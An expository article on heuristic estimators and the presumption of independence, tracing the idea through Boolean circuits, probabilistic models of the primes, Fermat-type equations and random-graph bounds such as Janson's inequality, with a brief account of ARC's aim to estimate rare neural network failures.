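# The Presumption of Independence and the Mathematics of Heuristic Estimators

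## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

A heuristic estimator is a procedure for making a best guess at a quantity that is exactly defined but infeasible to calculate. It takes the quantity's definition and a set of arguments about it, and returns a number, which later arguments may change. These arguments rely mainly on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated when no connection between them is known, and correcting the estimate if someone points one out. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way without fixed rules. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) posed the problem of writing down rules that a program could use to make such estimates and reject spurious arguments.

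### Probabilities for fixed facts

The quantities in question are not random. For example, SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns a string of bits into a 256-bit output, and either some 256-bit string has an output of all zeros or none does. A probability for such a statement describes the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited time to compute. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defines it as the best guess that a smart but computationally bounded gambler would make. Under this definition, the trillionth digit of π has a 50 per cent chance of being even, although the digit is fixed. Working mathematicians depend on judgments of this sort. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that they play an essential role in research, which requires an efficient search for proofs.

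For SHA-256 the guess takes three steps. First treat the inputs to every operation inside the function as independent. Each output bit then comes out as 0 with probability 1/2. Next treat the 256 output bits as independent of one another, which gives any particular string a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing all zeros. Finally treat the 2²⁵⁶ different strings as independent. The probability that at least one of them works is

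1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

The 63 per cent estimate is uncertain in two ways. Even if every step of the derivation is sound, the string may by chance not exist, just as a fair coin may land tails. Someone may also find a regularity in SHA-256 that the derivation ignored, and the estimate itself would then have to change. An argument that a further valid argument can overturn is called defeasible, and Christiano and colleagues stress that the probability measures only chance. An estimate of 100 per cent, such as the heuristic estimate that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes two apart), is therefore as open to revision as any other. How firmly to hold an estimate is a separate judgment about the subject. In their view, arguments that shift the SHA-256 estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, while one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in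 cryptanalysis.

### The presumption and the estimator

The expected value of X, written E[X], is its average weighted by probability. If X and Y are independent, then E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The presumption of independence uses this equation as the default guess when the reasoner has no information about how X and Y are related. For two events, the guess becomes P(A and B) = P(A)P(B). The argument for this default is based on symmetry. Someone who knows of no link between A and B has no more reason to guess that A makes B more likely than to guess that A makes B less likely. This supports zero as the best guess for the correlation, though the true correlation may not be small.

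Here, a heuristic argument is a derivation in which every step is deductively valid except those that presume independence or some generalisation of it. This excludes other kinds of plausible reasoning, such as trusting a theorem because it holds in many special cases.

Presuming independence can greatly simplify a calculation. Suppose that fifteen frictionless billiard balls start at random places on the left half of a table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Describing the table takes 60 numbers (two for each ball's position and two for its velocity), and the probability distribution over those numbers soon becomes far too complicated to write down. If we presume that the balls are independent, we only need a distribution over the four numbers for a single ball. Christiano and colleagues use this method to estimate that after 20 seconds each ball has almost exactly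 a 50% chance of being on either half. The same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules. But it overlooks the possibility that all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the line that divides the table, and far enough apart that they never collide and never leave the left half. The bias towards the left from this possibility shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵ as the time t grows, while the bias that the calculation predicts shrinks exponentially, so the overlooked possibility eventually accounts for most of the true bias.

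A heuristic estimator would formalize such reasoning, much as a proof verifier formalizes proof. A proof verifier is an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "not shown". "Not shown" means only that the purported proof was invalid, and doesn't indicate how likely the statement is. A heuristic estimator, G(X | π₁, …, πₙ), is an efficient program that takes a quantity X and arguments π₁ to πₙ and always returns a number. Without any arguments, it returns a default estimate, G(X). It can estimate the probability of a statement if X is defined as 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false.

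A verifier can stop at the first valid proof, but the estimator needs a set of arguments because no single one is conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to weigh both.

This definition alone is very weak. An estimator could accept only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and return the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. If two bits A and B have definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them, this estimator gives 1/2 for the product AB, whereas the presumption of independence gives 1/4. It also gives 1/2 to each of the other three combinations of values, so its estimates for the four combinations add up to 2, even though exactly one of them must hold. Christiano and colleagues therefore add coherence conditions, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that satisfied them all.

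### A circuit with three inputs

The simplest setting they propose for studying the problem is the Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a list of nodes, each with the value 0 or 1. Some nodes are inputs. Every other node is a gate, which applies a logical operation to the values of two earlier nodes. AND gives 1 if both values are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The value of the last node is the output. The quantity to estimate is the fraction of all inputs for which the output is 1, or equivalently the probability that the output is 1 when fair coin flips set the inputs.

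The crudest estimator presumes that the two nodes feeding each gate are independent. It gives each circuit input probability 1/2. If the nodes feeding a gate have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gets pq, an OR gate gets 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and an XOR gate gets p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Christiano and colleagues apply this estimator to a circuit with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. The six gates below match every value they give for that circuit.

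| Gate | Operation | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g₂ | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g₃ | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g₄ | g₁ AND g₂ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| g₅ | g₂ AND g₃ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| g₆ (output) | g₄ XOR g₅ | 30/64 | 2/8 (16/64) |

The first five estimates are exactly right. This includes g₄, even though z₁ affects both of the gates that feed it, because z₃ affects g₂ but not g₁ and so acts as an independent coin toss. The presumption fails at the last gate, an XOR of two AND gates that both take g₂ as an input. Whenever g₂ is 0, both AND gates are 0. They are both 1 for two of the eight inputs, a probability of 16/64, where independence would give 9/64. An XOR gate gives 1 only when its inputs differ, and these differ less often than independence would predict. The output is 1 for just two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

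The repair follows a rule older than the paper. In a 2012 blog post about the ABC conjecture in number theory, the mathematician Terence Tao stated two heuristics, and Christiano and colleagues credit him with articulating the presumption of independence in essentially their form. Tao's basic heuristic is to expect events to behave as if independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. His advanced heuristic is to expect events with some obvious correlation, but no further suspected one, to behave as if independent *given* whatever causes that correlation.

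In the circuit, the obvious cause is g₂. When g₂ is 0, the output is 0. When g₂ is 1, the two AND gates copy g₁ and g₃, and if these are independent with probability 3/4 each, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since g₂ is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or 12/64, which reduces the error from 14/64 to 4/64. The remaining error comes from a link between g₁ and g₃. They share the input z₂, and when g₂ is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1. Accounting for z₂ alone makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 8/64. Adding the fact about z₁ and z₃ brings it to the correct 16/64. Christiano and colleagues expect even an ideal estimator's estimates to get worse at times, because a valid argument can by chance push an estimate away from the truth.

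Under Tao's rules, the mathematician decides which correlations are obvious and which deserve suspicion. Christiano and colleagues want a program that applies the same rules without such judgment calls.

### Deducing an average and sampling it

One can approximate how often a circuit outputs 1 without a heuristic argument, by running it on random inputs and taking the fraction of ones. This method, Monte Carlo sampling, even satisfies the definition of a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish inductive estimates, which extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones, from deductive estimates, which derive the average from the circuit's definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety organisation where they wrote the paper, now calls deductive estimates "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume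 that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose that a function assigns a number to every string of n bits, and that the only available argument gives an average of 0. The function is then computed for a hundred strings and equals 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because only a hundred of the 2ⁿ values have been computed and it has no argument that connects them to the others.

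Sampling clearly gives the better estimate here. Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand random inputs, all with output 1, are more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration could undo that evidence. They object that the thousand runs don't explain why the circuit outputs 1.

Christiano and colleagues reason by analogy with proofs. A short proof that a circuit always outputs 1 identifies the features responsible, and so shows how one could alter the circuit and keep the behaviour. Sampling doesn't identify those features, and it would give the same figure if a cryptographer had scrambled the circuit beyond recognition, whereas an efficient proof about the scrambled circuit would require unscrambling it. Neither observation depends on the certainty that proofs provide, so an argument that gives up certainty and keeps the deductive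 form might still explain the behaviour. The analogy doesn't establish this, and one awkward case is a "proof" that simply checks all 2ⁿ inputs, which is deductive but gives no insight. Christiano and colleagues accept it as an explanation, but a very bad one.

The analogy assumes that facts depend on one another in a particular order. The definition of a circuit entails structural facts about it, and these determine whether each output is 0 or 1. A deductive estimate works forwards from the definition, while someone who samples works backwards from the outputs, inferring that some structural fact must have produced them without finding out which.

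Sampling differs from proof even when the sampler uses no random numbers. A deterministic sampler can run the circuit on f(0), f(1), …, f(k), where f is a fixed function whose values look random. Computer scientists strongly believe that there are functions f for which this gives the right answer in the long run for every circuit. But the procedure still extrapolates from the inputs it has tried, and it shows no more than random sampling does about why the circuit behaves as it does.

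Conversely, a mechanistic estimate can use random numbers. Suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰ has a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we presume that the scores average 0 and are uncorrelated. We then pick m numbers at random and add up their scores. The sampling estimate of the average score divides this sum by m, while a mechanistic estimate divides it by 2³⁰, because it still presumes an average of 0 for every number we didn't pick.

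### Why the Alignment Research Center wants such estimators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to predict neural network failures that are too rare for tests to reveal. Developers judge a network mainly by running it on examples, but as Mark Xu discussed in an interview with Daniel Filan, a million clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of one in a billion. An estimate deduced from the network's internals does not require observing a failure. If a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows them to be independent, ARC puts the combined probability at 10⁻¹⁸ after about three million samples, where direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. This estimate depends on independence, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Jenner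 (2022), in *ARC paper*, places the approach between interpretability, which aims at explanations that humans can understand, and formal verification, which requires certainty. For networks with random weights, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report sample-free estimates whose advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. But for large trained networks such as GPT-5.6, ARC's executive director concedes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way at present to learn how often the model solves simple random mathematics problems is to run it and count.

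## Making and correcting an estimate about the primes

Heuristic arguments are easiest to judge in number theory, where a computer can often count what the argument estimates. Based on a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field, Christiano and colleagues guess that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They judged for themselves which arguments were convincing, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously. For about 30 per cent of the conjectures, the argument needs only a model of the primes that Harald Cramér published in 1936.

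Cramér started from the prime number theorem, which gives the density of primes near a large number x as about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. Gauss had arrived at this density by counting. He divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and tabulated how many blocks contained no primes, one prime and so on (Soundararajan, 2006). Cramér replaced the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. If a property holds for the random set with probability 1, that suggests it holds for the primes too.

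### Twin primes up to one million

Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs (x, x + 2) up to one million consist of two primes. In the Cramér model, whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, so a number near N starts such a pair with probability 1/ln²N. Multiplying by N gives N/ln²N, or about 5,240 pairs for N = 1,000,000. This is too crude, because it applies the density of primes near one million to all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common. *Prime number heuristics* (Ekedahl, 2005) adds up the probability for each x separately and gets 6,246. The true count is 8,169.

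Most of the shortfall comes from divisibility by small primes, which the model ignores. Take divisibility by 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 works in the other direction. Two unrelated numbers both escape it with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, whereas x and x + 2 both escape it only if x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. The estimate should therefore shrink by a factor of 3/4. For any prime p above 2, x must avoid two of the p possible remainders, and the factor is

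(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

The factors for different primes can be multiplied together because remainders on division by distinct primes p and q are independent. The Chinese remainder theorem proves that each pair of remainders occurs exactly once in any block of pq consecutive numbers. The product over all primes is 2C₂ ≈ 1.3203, where C₂ ≈ 0.6602 is the twin prime constant.

| Primes taken into account | New factor | Estimate of T |
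|---|---|---|
| none | | 6,246 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,493 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,784 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| all | | 8,247 |

In the notation of heuristic estimators, G(T) is 6,246 and G(T | π) is 12,493, where π is the argument about divisibility by 2. The argument is valid, but it more than doubles the error, and only the later corrections bring the estimate close to the true value.

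Pintz (2007) points out in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's Probabilistic Model for Primes* that the British mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured the same constant by a different route. Their formula replaces the sum with an integral, 2C₂ ∫ dt/ln²t from 2 to N, which comes to about 8,248 for one million. This is 79 too many, an error of 1 per cent. If each pair occurred by chance, the count would typically vary by about the square root of its expected value, here 91, so the error is no larger than chance would produce. In a table that Snell, Peterson and colleagues reproduce in the newsletter *Chance News*, the formula is off by about 750,000 out of 1.18 trillion for the count up to 10¹⁵, which is also less than the square root of the count, about 1.08 million.

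The method extends to other patterns of primes. For k numbers at fixed distances from one another, each prime p contributes a factor (1 − ν/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k, where ν is the number of different remainders the distances leave when divided by p. For the pair (x, x + 1), the factor at p = 2 is zero because one of the two numbers is always even. Without that correction, the Cramér model would give infinitely many such prime pairs with probability 1. Ekedahl applies the same method to primes of the form n² + 1. For n up to one million, he estimates 54,025 such primes, and the actual count is 54,110.

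### An independence argument that is wrong by a constant

These estimates take the density 1/ln x from the prime number theorem, but Christiano and colleagues also derive it heuristically. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p fails to divide x with probability 1 − 1/p. If these events are independent, the probability that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. This product gives the density of primes at x in terms of the primes below x, so they treat it as a recurrence, whose solution is 1/ln x.

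The answer is right, but the formula is false for the actual primes. Franz Mertens proved in the nineteenth century that the product approaches e^(−γ)/ln x, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant and e^(−γ) is about 0.56. Near one million, the product is about 4.1 per cent, while the density of primes is 7.2 per cent.

One mistake is that the product includes unnecessary tests. Every composite number x has a prime factor no larger than √x, so x must be prime if no prime up to √x divides it. The product still lowers the estimate for every prime between √x and x. Stopping at √x doubles the product, because ln √x is half of ln x. The result is about 1.12/ln x, or 8.1 per cent near one million, which is now too high.

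The other mistake is assuming independence. Snell and colleagues give a small example. Of the numbers from 1 to 12, half are divisible by 2, a third by 3 and a sixth by both, so divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are exactly independent. Among the numbers from 1 to 13, the fractions are 6/13, 4/13 and 2/13, and 2/13 is not the product of the other two. For all the primes up to 1,000, exact independence requires a block of numbers whose length has more than 400 digits, and the numbers up to one million are a tiny part of it. None of them has three different prime factors above 100, for instance, though independence gives this a positive probability. Each discrepancy is small, but the number of primes involved grows with x, and the combined effect does not shrink to zero as x grows.

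The recurrence still gives the right density because a constant factor does not change the recurrence. Suppose the density f(x) is a constant K times the product. Each new prime near x multiplies the density by 1 − 1/x, and such primes occur at a rate of f(x) per whole number, so the density falls at the rate f(x)²/x, whatever the value of K. Every solution has the form 1/(ln x + C), which approaches 1/ln x. For the actual primes, K is e^γ, about 1.78.

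In 1958 the philosopher David Hawkins described a random process for which the original formula is true. The process starts with the whole numbers from 2 upwards and deletes each with probability 1/2. If the first survivor is 3, it is called a random prime, and each larger number is deleted with probability 1/3. If the next survivor is 5, each larger number is deleted with probability 1/5, and so on. Snell and colleagues report a proof that, with probability 1, the number of random primes up to n is close to n/ln n for large n.

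The twin prime correction avoids the problem because it uses products only in a ratio. Ekedahl divides the probability that neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by a small prime by the same probability for two unrelated numbers. He takes the overall density from the prime number theorem. He expects the errors in the two products to cancel, which is another heuristic step, but the counts support it.

### Where random models of the primes fail

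Mathematicians knew that the Cramér model ignored small primes, but according to Pintz they believed for fifty years that it gave correct answers about the number of primes in an interval, even a short one. In the model, an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)^λ, for a fixed λ above 2, almost certainly contains close to (ln x)^(λ−1) primes once x is large. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the actual primes. For every such λ, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval has too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others for which it has too few.

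Maier's proof uses the same discrepancy as Mertens's product. Let Q be the product of all primes up to z, where z is a little smaller than ln x, and call a number a candidate if it has no prime factor up to z. Between z and z², the candidates are exactly the primes, and there are fewer of them than the product of (1 − 1/p) implies, by a factor of about 1.12. The pattern of candidates repeats every Q numbers, so the same shortage occurs after every multiple of Q. Primes are spread almost evenly among the candidates, so some of these intervals are also short of primes. For other interval lengths, there are more candidates than the product implies.

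Andrew Granville repaired the model by first discarding every number with a small prime factor, up to roughly ln x, and raising the probability for the rest to compensate. This changes Cramér's best-known conjecture, that the largest gap between consecutive primes up to x is about ln²x. An interval just after a multiple of Q has fewer candidates, so it is more likely to contain no primes. In Granville's model the largest gap is at least 2e^(−γ) ln²x, or about 1.12 ln²x. Computation has not settled which prediction is right. Excluding the very smallest primes, the highest known ratio of a gap to ln²x is 0.92, which is below both predictions. It occurs at the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371.

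Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, propose a model closer to the way primes arise. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes by deleting the multiples of each smaller prime, which are the numbers that leave remainder 0. In the new model, each prime p instead deletes the numbers that leave one randomly chosen remainder. To get the right density near x, the sieve has to stop at about x^0.56, so that the product of (1 − 1/p) equals 1/ln x. The exponent is e^(−γ), which Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, calls "Pólya's magic exponent". Near one million, the model sieves by primes up to about 2,300, although sieving up to 1,000 is enough to find the actual primes.

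Banks and colleagues prove that their random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula for a wide range of patterns, with errors as small as mathematicians conjecture for the primes. Granville's model has much larger errors because it accounts for only the smallest primes. The new model's largest gap depends on an unsolved problem about how few numbers in an interval can survive when the remainders are chosen to delete as many numbers as possible. If the usual conjecture about that problem is correct, the largest gap is again about 1.12 ln²x, but the proved bounds allow gaps longer by a slowly growing factor. The count of primes in intervals shorter than ln²x is also unsettled. In *Primes in Short Intervals*, Granville and Lumley (2020) offer heuristic conjectures about its maximum and minimum, but concede that the data may call for modifications.

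Pintz describes a second failure of the Cramér model, which concerns the count of all primes up to x. Ekedahl's table gives an expected 455,055,615 primes up to 10¹⁰ and a true count of 455,052,511. The difference is about 3,100, while random variation in the Cramér model would typically produce one of about 21,000. If the Riemann hypothesis (the main open conjecture about the distribution of primes) is true, the errors are on average smaller than the model implies at every scale, by a factor that grows with x. Cramér himself proved the result behind this in 1920, sixteen years before he published the model. Granville's repair doesn't fix the problem. Pintz shows that a model that picks primes independently from a set of candidates can have errors this small only if nearly all the candidates are actually prime. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, finds that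 the suitably corrected model seems to describe twin primes more closely than it describes the primes.

### Fermat's equation and Euler's

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so the truth is known, but Christiano and colleagues ask what the presumption of independence gives without a proof. Let b be no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is

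aⁿ × (a/aⁿ) × ((2^(1/n) − 1)a/aⁿ) = (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

They then presume that different values of a are independent too. For n = 4, the terms shrink like 1/a², and the chance of any solution is 2.8 per cent. The chance is 0.14 per cent for n = 5 and 0.005 per cent for all larger exponents together.

The estimate for n = 4 changes with further considerations. The smallest a with a fourth power in its range is 6, which accounts for about half a percentage point of the estimate. The only fourth power there is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296, so there is no solution with a = 6. This lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent. If a and b share a factor in some solution, dividing it out gives a smaller solution, so someone who has already considered all smaller values of a can ignore such cases. On average this leaves 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the possibilities, which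 lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent.

Two other corrections raise the estimate. Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of their range, which brings the estimate to 1.7 per cent. Fourth powers also leave only remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5, and allowing for this brings it to 2.2 per cent. Other divisors lead to similar adjustments, some upward and some downward. Checking small cases changes the estimate far more, because the expected number of solutions falls quickly as a and n grow. After a modest number of checks, Christiano and colleagues reach 99.99 per cent confidence that there is no solution for any n above 3.

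For n = 3 the terms shrink only like 1/a, so their sum grows without limit and the estimated chance of a solution is 100 per cent. Solutions should still be very rare, with about three for a up to one million. A search that far finds none, which has a probability of about 5 per cent under the heuristic. That is suspicious but far from decisive. However, a formula turns any solution of the cubic equation into larger ones, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This algebra shows that different values of a are very far from independent, and it lowers the estimate from 100 per cent to 0.

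In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and the density of fourth powers near N⁴ is proportional to 1/N³. Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same expected number of solutions, so there should be infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

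The heuristic applies to both equations in the same way. For the cubic, there are about N² ways to choose a and b, and the density of cubes near N³ is proportional to 1/N², so each doubling of N again adds a constant amount to the expected number of solutions. A search of all numbers up to 400,000 would also have found no solution to either equation. The equations differ only in the algebraic link between large and small solutions, which Christiano and colleagues regard as peculiar to the cubic. They say that when the simple heuristic gives a very small number of solutions, it is typically right.

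### Which correlations to include, and when to stop

For twin primes it is easy to decide when to stop adding small primes, because the factor for p differs from 1 by only about 1/p². All the primes above 100 together change the estimate by about 0.2 per cent. There could still be a correlation of some other kind, and nobody has proved the Hardy–Littlewood formula.

In other problems, a correction can change an estimate from infinite to finite. Ekedahl considers primes of the form 2^m + 1. Such a number has a default probability of about 1/(m ln 2) of being prime, and these probabilities add up to infinity. But if m has an odd factor greater than 1, then 2^m + 1 factors algebraically and cannot be prime. Only the exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on remain, and their probabilities add up to a finite expected number of primes.

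The number of correlations that matter also depends on the question. Ekedahl defends Cramér's model by arguing that Maier's counterexamples concern intervals of medium length, and that estimates such as the number of twin primes do not need that much precision. Christiano and colleagues object that mathematicians decide informally which questions the model can be used for. Their judgment about short intervals was wrong until 1985.

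Pintz notes that a model no longer conflicts with the primes if it discards all numbers with a prime factor up to √x, because the remaining candidates are themselves primes and each has probability 1. But calculating with this model requires finding the primes, which the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

An estimator also cannot accept every true statement about the primes as a correction. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who may prove any property of the primes, and then treat them as a random set with that property, can reach any conclusion. For example, one property a set can have is that it either has no twin pairs between one million and ten million or agrees with the primes on every number up to 10¹⁰⁰. The primes have this property because they agree with themselves. A random set from the Cramér model is extremely unlikely to meet either condition, but far less likely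 to meet the second. Almost all random sets with the property therefore have no twin pairs in that range, although the primes have 50,811. A mathematician would dismiss this argument and accept the one about divisibility by 3, but Christiano and colleagues could not state a general rule that does the same.

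## Proving that weak dependence does little harm

The twin prime estimate has no bound on the error from unnoticed correlations. For many random objects, mathematicians can bound this error because they can list which events affect one another. This section covers the second moment method, Janson's inequality and the Lovász local lemma, which all bound the probability that none of a large collection of events occurs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of this probability, the independence guess, which is the product of the probabilities that each event fails to occur.

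### The second moment method

Let X be the number of events that occur, with mean μ = E[X]. A large mean does not show that X is usually above zero, because X could almost always be zero and be extremely large with some tiny probability, as Zhao points out in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*. For example, suppose a random graph on 100 vertices has no 4-cliques (sets of four vertices with all six edges between them) with probability 0.9999, and otherwise has all 3,921,225 possible ones. The mean number of 4-cliques is then about 392.

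A small variance excludes this. The variance, Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²], is the average squared distance of X from its mean. Whenever X = 0, that squared distance is μ². These cases alone contribute μ² × P(X = 0) to the variance, and the other cases cannot contribute a negative amount. Therefore

P(X = 0) ≤ Var(X)/μ².

To see where correlations enter, write X as X₁ + … + X_N, where Xᵢ is 1 if event i occurs and 0 if not. Expanding the square gives

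Var(X) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The covariance of a pair is E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ], which is exactly the error of the presumption of independence for that pair. The first sum is at most μ, so if every covariance is zero, P(X = 0) is at most 1/μ. Otherwise the bound depends on how large the total covariance is compared with μ². Individual pairs may be strongly correlated if there are few enough of them.

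Let X be the number of triangles in a random graph with 100 vertices, where each pair of vertices independently has an edge with probability p = 0.1. There are 161,700 sets of three vertices, and each forms a triangle with probability p³ = 0.001, so μ = 161.7. Two triangles are correlated only if they share an edge, as about 23.5 million pairs can. Without these correlations, the variance would be 161.5. The covariances add 423.5, bringing it to 585. The bound is therefore 585/161.7², or 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent under independence.

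The method fails when the events occur in large bunches. For example, in a random graph with n = 10⁹ vertices and edge probability p = 8 × 10⁻⁷, each vertex has about 800 neighbours. Let X count the copies of a five-vertex shape, a 4-clique with one further vertex attached by a single edge. The expected number of 4-cliques is n⁴p⁶/24, or about 0.011, so the chance that the graph contains any is at most 1.1 per cent. X is zero without a 4-clique, but a single 4-clique produces about 4 × 800 = 3,200 copies of the shape, so the mean of X is about 35. The ratio Var(X)/μ² is about 90, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

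Here the remedy is to compute the expected count for every part of the shape as well as for the whole. Béla Bollobás proved in 1981 that any fixed shape almost certainly appears once every part has a large expected count. This check is not enough for shapes that grow with the graph. *Thresholds vs. expectation thresholds for non-spanning graphs* (2026) constructs shapes with m vertices, for any m up to n, that need a larger p than the best simple calculation with expected values predicts, by a factor of at least order √(log m). In all earlier examples with a substantial gap, the shape used more than half of the graph's vertices.

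### Janson's inequality

The second moment method proves that an outcome is unlikely but does not show that the independence guess is accurate. Janson's inequality does, for events of a particular form. Each element of some set appears at random, independently of the others, and each event is that a specified group of elements all appear. For triangles, the elements are the edges and each group is the three edges between three vertices. Let Δ be the sum, over all pairs of groups that overlap, of the probability that both groups appear. Then

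∏(1 − P(Aᵢ)) ≤ P(X = 0) ≤ e^(−μ+Δ),

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the events. The left-hand side is the independence guess, so here it is a proven lower bound.

For n = 100 and p = 0.02, the calculation is short:

- The mean is μ = 161,700 × 0.02³ = 1.2936.
- The independence guess is (1 − 0.02³)^161,700 = 0.274.
- Two triangles that share an edge have five edges between them, so Δ = 23,527,350 × 0.02⁵ = 0.0753.
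- Janson's upper bound is e^(−1.2936+0.0753) = 0.296.

The true probability that the graph has no triangle therefore lies between 27.4 and 29.6 per cent. The second moment method gives only an upper bound of 86 per cent.

The lower bound comes from Harris's inequality, which states that two increasing events are never negatively correlated. An event is increasing if adding edges can never stop it from occurring. The absences of two triangles are also never negatively correlated. If one triangle is absent, its edges are less likely to be present, so any triangle that shares an edge with it is more likely to be absent.

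The proof of the upper bound takes the sets of three vertices one at a time. P(X = 0) is the product of the factors 1 − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the probability that set i forms a triangle given that none of the earlier sets does. Conditioning only on the earlier sets that share no edge with set i would leave its probability at P(Aᵢ), because they depend on different edges. Each earlier set j that does share an edge lowers rᵢ by at most P(Aᵢ and Aⱼ), because by Harris's inequality the absence of other triangles cannot make Aᵢ and Aⱼ more likely to occur together. Since 1 − r is at most e^(−r), the product is at most e^(−μ+Δ), where μ is the sum of the probabilities P(Aᵢ) and Δ is the sum of the deductions, with each overlapping pair counted once. Riordan and Warnke (2012), in *The Janson inequalities for general up-sets*, showed that Harris's inequality is enough for this argument, which therefore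 works for all increasing events.

The ratio of Δ to μ is about 1.5np², which is 6 per cent in this example. The two bounds are close when p is far below n^(−1/2), or 0.1 for a graph of 100 vertices. For larger p, e^(−μ+Δ) can exceed 1, but a second form of the inequality, e^(−μ²/(4Δ)), still applies. Its proof applies the first form to a random selection of the events. Leaving out events cannot lower the probability that none occurs, so a bound for the selection also holds for the full set. If each event is kept with probability q, μ is multiplied by q and Δ by q² on average. For p = 0.1, the best choice keeps about a third of the possible triangles. In *The lower tail*, Janson and Warnke (2014) describe the result as usually an exponential version of Chebyshev's inequality, the general form of the second moment bound.

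| p | Mean number of triangles | Independence guess | Second moment upper bound | Janson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.29 | 0.274 | 0.861 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 161.7 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.022 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 20,212.5 | 10⁻⁹³⁷⁷ | 0.0018 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

At p = 0.5 the independence guess is still a valid lower bound, but it is far too low. Split the vertices into two halves of 50. The probability that none of the 2,450 pairs within a half has an edge is 2⁻²⁴⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷³⁸, and a graph with no such edges cannot contain a triangle, so the probability of no triangles is at least that high. The independence guess is too low because it counts the absence of each of the 161,700 possible triangles as a separate coincidence, when 2,450 missing edges are enough to rule them all out. According to *Janson Inequalities*, another chapter of Zhao's notes, this is also the typical way for a large sparse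 graph with p well above n^(−1/2) to have no triangles. In such graphs, the probability of no triangles has nearly the same logarithm as the probability that the vertices can be split into two groups with no edges inside either.

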